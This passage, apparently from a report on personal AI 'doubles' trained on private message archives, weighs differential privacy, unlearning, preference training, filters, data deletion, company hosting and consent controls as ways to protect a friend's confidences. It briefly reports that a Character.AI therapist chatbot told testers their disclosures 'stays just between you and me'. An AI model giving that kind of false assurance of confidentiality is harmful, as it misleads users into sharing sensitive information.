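
M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two training sets that differ by one unit, and S is any set of possible results. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Szep and colleagues used ε between 2 and 8 and a δ of 0.00001.

Suppose the unit is one message and ε is 2. Including a message in training can then make any result at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance. If a model trained without Nadia's message would answer some question with "MS" 1% of the time, a model trained with it could give that answer at most about 7.4% of the time.

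But people reveal things over many messages, and the limits add up. For k messages, the bound on ε is

ε(k) = kε

The median conversation in the archive behind the Personal Imitation Game has five messages. With ε at 2 for each message, the bound for the whole conversation is 10. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the 1% chance could rise to certainty without breaking the guarantee. The average conversation has 94 messages and a bound of 188, which is worthless because e¹⁸⁸ has 82 digits. The allowance δ also grows with the number of messages. It starts at 0.00001 for one message, but from seven messages on it exceeds 1 and the inequality permits anything.

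A bound of 188 describes the worst case and doesn't show that the model leaks. More careful calculations can give a smaller number. But the guarantee weakens with every message, so it is weakest for the friends who confided most often. Even protecting a single message takes some care, because standard software usually protects one training record, and Nadia's message may appear as context in ten of them.

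To protect Nadia as a person, D and D′ would have to differ by everything that came from her. Tom could lower ε for each message until the total for her conversation was 2, which would mean about 0.02 per message for an average conversation and 0.0002 for the longest one, which has 10,004 messages. Or the software could combine all of Nadia's records into a single change at each step and limit its size. The noise would then have to hide one person among 2,949 instead of one message among 434,085, so it would be much larger relative to what the model learns. Nadia's ten years of messages would also have no more influence than a single "hey" from a match. Since a few people account for most of the text, Tom would lose much of the material that teaches the model how he writes to his friends.

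It would still be unclear which records count as Nadia's. A group chat belongs to several people, and Tom may have discussed her illness with his sister. Szep and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides who contributed a record but does not account for whom the record is about. If the same fact occurs in records from two people, protecting each person's records separately does not protect the fact. Tom would need to label every passage about Nadia, whoever wrote it. If he could do that reliably, he could delete those passages instead.

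### Four countermeasures compared

Szep and colleagues tested differential privacy against three other countermeasures:

- Unlearning continues training after fine-tuning to make chosen details less likely, while keeping the model close to its own earlier predictions.
- Preference training also follows fine-tuning. It gives the model pairs of passages, one with real personal details and one with placeholders, and trains it to favour the placeholders.
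- Regularisation alternates between ordinary fine-tuning and the unlearning step.

The table shows the results for the German discharge letters. The hits are from the easier test, which gave the model each name's first letter. The task score measures how close a model's care plan was in meaning to the real one, with a maximum of 1. Results for the one-billion-weight model are averages over three to five training runs, except those for the base model and regularisation. The eight-billion-weight model had one run per method.

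| Method | Hits, 1B model | Different names, 1B | Task score, 1B | Hits, 8B model | Task score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 25 | 15 | 0.52 | 83 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 14.0 | 0.72 | 48 | 0.74 |
| Differential privacy (ε = 6) | 27.3 | 13.0 | 0.70 | 50 | 0.72 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 | 13.8 | 0.70 | 51 | 0.64 |
| Preference training | 31.0 | 13.0 | 0.72 | 3 | 0.70 |
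| Regularisation | 6,841 | 142 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

On the small model, differential privacy cut the average number of hits by 40%, and unlearning and preference training each cut it by about a third. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the unusual run with 91 hits raises the average for ordinary fine-tuning, and without it the reductions would be 10–20%. The number of different names hardly changed with any of the three methods. Regularisation made the leak far worse, which Szep and colleagues attribute to its two training goals conflicting.

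On the larger model, differential privacy and unlearning achieved nothing, but preference training left only three hits. The base model, which had never trained on the letters, had 83, so preference training must have taught the model to withhold names in general, including those it could have guessed. This is useful if people can only chat with the model. But the details may still be in the weights, and someone who has the weights could try to undo the preference training with further training.

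Differential privacy did worse when an attacker could try repeatedly. With 32 attempts per prompt, the small model produced 1,109 hits under differential privacy, 849 after ordinary fine-tuning and 733 after preference training. On the synthetic financial documents, differential privacy lowered accuracy on the sorting task from 87% to 75% at ε = 6 and to 66% at ε = 2. Extracted names fell only from 3,601 to 3,563 and 3,304 respectively, and the base model had already produced 3,402.

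Szep and colleagues also describe training with differential privacy as unstable, with results that varied substantially between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, they call it the most stable method because its results changed little across three runs with different random starting values. Both can be true if good settings are hard to find but give consistent results once found. For the discharge letters, those settings included batches of 1,024 records, up from 128. Batches that large would allow only about 12 updates per pass through Guo's 12,151 conversations, so Tom would have trouble using the method on one person's archive.

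Unlearning has a different problem when the goal is to protect a particular person. The researchers applied it to 6,000 names in the letters but used none of those names in the extraction test. Their results therefore show whether forgetting some names makes a model reveal less about others, but not how well it would forget Nadia if Tom targeted her.

Tom could adapt preference training to his double by pairing a reply to Ben that reveals the diagnosis with one that doesn't. He would need similar pairs for many other secrets, and the model would have to learn that it may mention the MS to Nadia herself. The pairs would contain the secrets he wanted to hide, so he would have to protect them at least as carefully as the archive.

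### Filters and the owner's approval

An output filter checks each reply before it is sent. A simple one blocks names and phone numbers. A better one takes into account who will receive the message and what that person should know. Chen and colleagues found several studies that had tested such controls. But the filter needs some record of Nadia's secret to recognise it. It may also miss the request for somewhere with a lift, or block a harmless message about her birthday.

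An instruction in the prompt is not enough to protect partners. Wellyanto and colleagues told their system not to repeat itself, but friends still complained of repetition. The team argues that limiting what a double may do requires separate controls that classify its actions and block some of them. These controls work only while Tom runs the system, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without them.

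Tom can catch hints that software would miss by reading every draft before it goes out, but only if he remembers what Nadia told him in confidence. This review takes much of the time the double was supposed to save. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests interrupt people and create extra work, and a tired owner may start approving everything. A reasonable compromise would let the double send messages like "running ten minutes late" by itself, but hold any reply that concerns a third person for his approval. Approval doesn't protect Nadia from Tom himself, or from a thief who copies his files.

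### If a partner refuses later

Suppose Nadia finds out about the model after a year and wants her messages removed. Tom should be able to remove them whether or not she has a legal right to erasure, and retrieval makes this much easier. He deletes the passages that contain her messages or discuss her, then rebuilds the index. He also has to delete old backups and any summaries the system made from her chats. Chen and colleagues report that deletion from memories shared by several users did not work consistently.

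If Tom fine-tuned the model, he has to retrain from the base model without Nadia's messages, then destroy every copy of the old version. Retraining is more reliable than unlearning because the new model is never trained on her deleted messages, although it could still learn about her from passages he overlooked. He should also leave out anything the old model wrote, since its replies could contain her diagnosis.

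Separate adapters might make removal quicker. Tom could train one LoRA adapter on his chats with people who had firmly agreed and another on his chats with Nadia:

W = W₀ + ΔW(common) + ΔW(Nadia)

Each ΔW is one adapter's correction to the base model's weights. If Nadia refuses, Tom deletes hers. Until then, he can load it only when the double writes to her, so it can't reveal anything to Ben. In Szep and colleagues' tests, an adapter with r = 8 for the one-billion-weight model had 5.6 million numbers. At two bytes each, that is about 11 megabytes, so storing several dozen adapters is easy. But most partners wrote too little to train an adapter of their own, and combining two adapters may make the writing worse. Tom could put 20 people in each adapter and retrain only that group's adapter when somebody refuses. This protects Nadia only if her secrets are not in the common adapter, and nobody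 seems to have tested the arrangement on private chats.

Tom can honour Nadia's refusal only if he knows which messages are hers. The Personal Imitation Game deleted the list that linked codes to names, which also made it harder to find one friend's messages in the processed archive if she objected. An owner who expects to keep a model for years should probably keep such a list, encrypted and stored separately from the training data.

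### At home or on a company's servers

Training the model on a home computer keeps the archive away from a company's staff, its future owners and anyone who hacks its servers. A copy on those servers would also give the authorities another place to ask for messages. According to Sataua, the security specialist Paul Walsh made this point about ChatGPT's Messages plugin, calling such a copy a possible "side door" around encryption.

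A company can also change hands. Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that users' private conversations were on offer along with the models and training data. A chatbot on the service, posing as a therapist, had told testers that whatever they shared "stays just between you and me".

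Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block Character.ai's bankruptcy sale. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed in November and is backed by an investment firm. It offered over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, brand and models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Character.ai says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the deal included $24.7 million in cash, covered 21 million user accounts and still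 faced a court hearing.

Character.AI's users were mostly writing to characters, so this was not a sale of uploaded message archives. But a company that hosts personal models could go bankrupt in the same way, and its most valuable assets might be the archives and the models trained on them. Tom would be a customer, with an account he could close and an email address on file for notices. Nadia would have neither, so she might never learn that a new owner had her messages.

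One weakness of home training is that nobody supervises Tom. A responsible host could refuse to build a model that imitates an ex, delete a partner's messages on request and keep a record of who used the model. When Tom trains at home, Nadia depends entirely on his judgement and on how well he secures his laptop. If he has to rent a server, he should download the adapter when training ends and delete everything he uploaded, though he can't check whether copies remain in the company's backups.

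### Notice and refusal in messaging apps

Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging platforms to build in consent controls, with notice to the other person as the minimum. The platform can reach both people, so it could tell Nadia when Tom connects their chat to an AI, let her refuse for that conversation, and let her withdraw permission later. Since April 2025, WhatsApp has offered a setting close to a refusal, which stops people from exporting a particular chat through the app. Most protections for people in Nadia's position are less advanced. In Chen and colleagues' review, researchers had built or tested responses to only 32 of 118 risks to or from other people, and opt-outs for bystanders were still proposals.

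Local copies are the main obstacle. A program that reads the message database on Tom's Mac never contacts Apple's messaging service, so the service can't block it or notify Nadia. The same is true when a program reads a chat that Tom exported last year. If Nadia refuses today, WhatsApp can stop the next export, but it can't recall the old file, and Tom could still copy messages by hand.

A veto over exports could also do harm. People save messages to prove threats, debts and harassment, and an abusive partner would be especially likely to refuse. Even a notice could be dangerous if it revealed to an abuser that the other person was collecting evidence. A refusal should therefore cover only use by AI and leave people free to keep their own records, but no messaging app can enforce that limit once a chat is an ordinary file. The dating apps that export only the user's own messages avoid the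 need for consent, but their exports leave out the context for the user's replies and any threats the other person made.

The default matters because many people ignore notices. If 2,000 of 2,949 partners never responded, an opt-in rule would exclude all 2,000 from the model and an opt-out rule would include them. Wellyanto and colleagues leave the choice open because nobody can collect consent from everyone in a ten-year-old archive, where some people have died or can no longer be reached. Complete consent is therefore unrealistic, but an opt-in rule would still work because it would leave those people out. Opt-in seems better for any system that other people can use or that imitates the partner. For a private drafting tool with sensitive chats removed, an opt-out rule with a clear notice and a long delay might be enough.

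### Takedown claims

For doubles already published, Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a procedure modelled on the DMCA, the American copyright law under which websites remove material after a complaint. Nadia would file an "identity infringement" claim, and the host would take down the unauthorised double. She would not need to hire a lawyer or prove a financial loss. The rule could also cover a model that imitates only her writing, which most laws on digital replicas do not cover.

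This procedure would work best against a public chatbot with her name and photo. If the model has no name, she would have to show that it imitates her, perhaps by giving the host more of her private messages for comparison. People could also abuse the procedure. A politician could use it against a parody, or an ex-husband against his former wife's account of their marriage. Owners would need a way to contest claims, and there would need to be a penalty for false ones. A takedown can't remove a model from someone's laptop or delete copies that others have downloaded, and it wouldn't stop Tom's authorised double of himself from revealing her diagnosis.

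Partners have few technical ways to protect themselves in advance. Researchers have developed ways to alter photos slightly to mislead face recognition, but Wellyanto and colleagues consider similar methods for text unproven. Nadia would have to apply such a method to every message before sending it, and it couldn't protect the messages she had already sent Tom.
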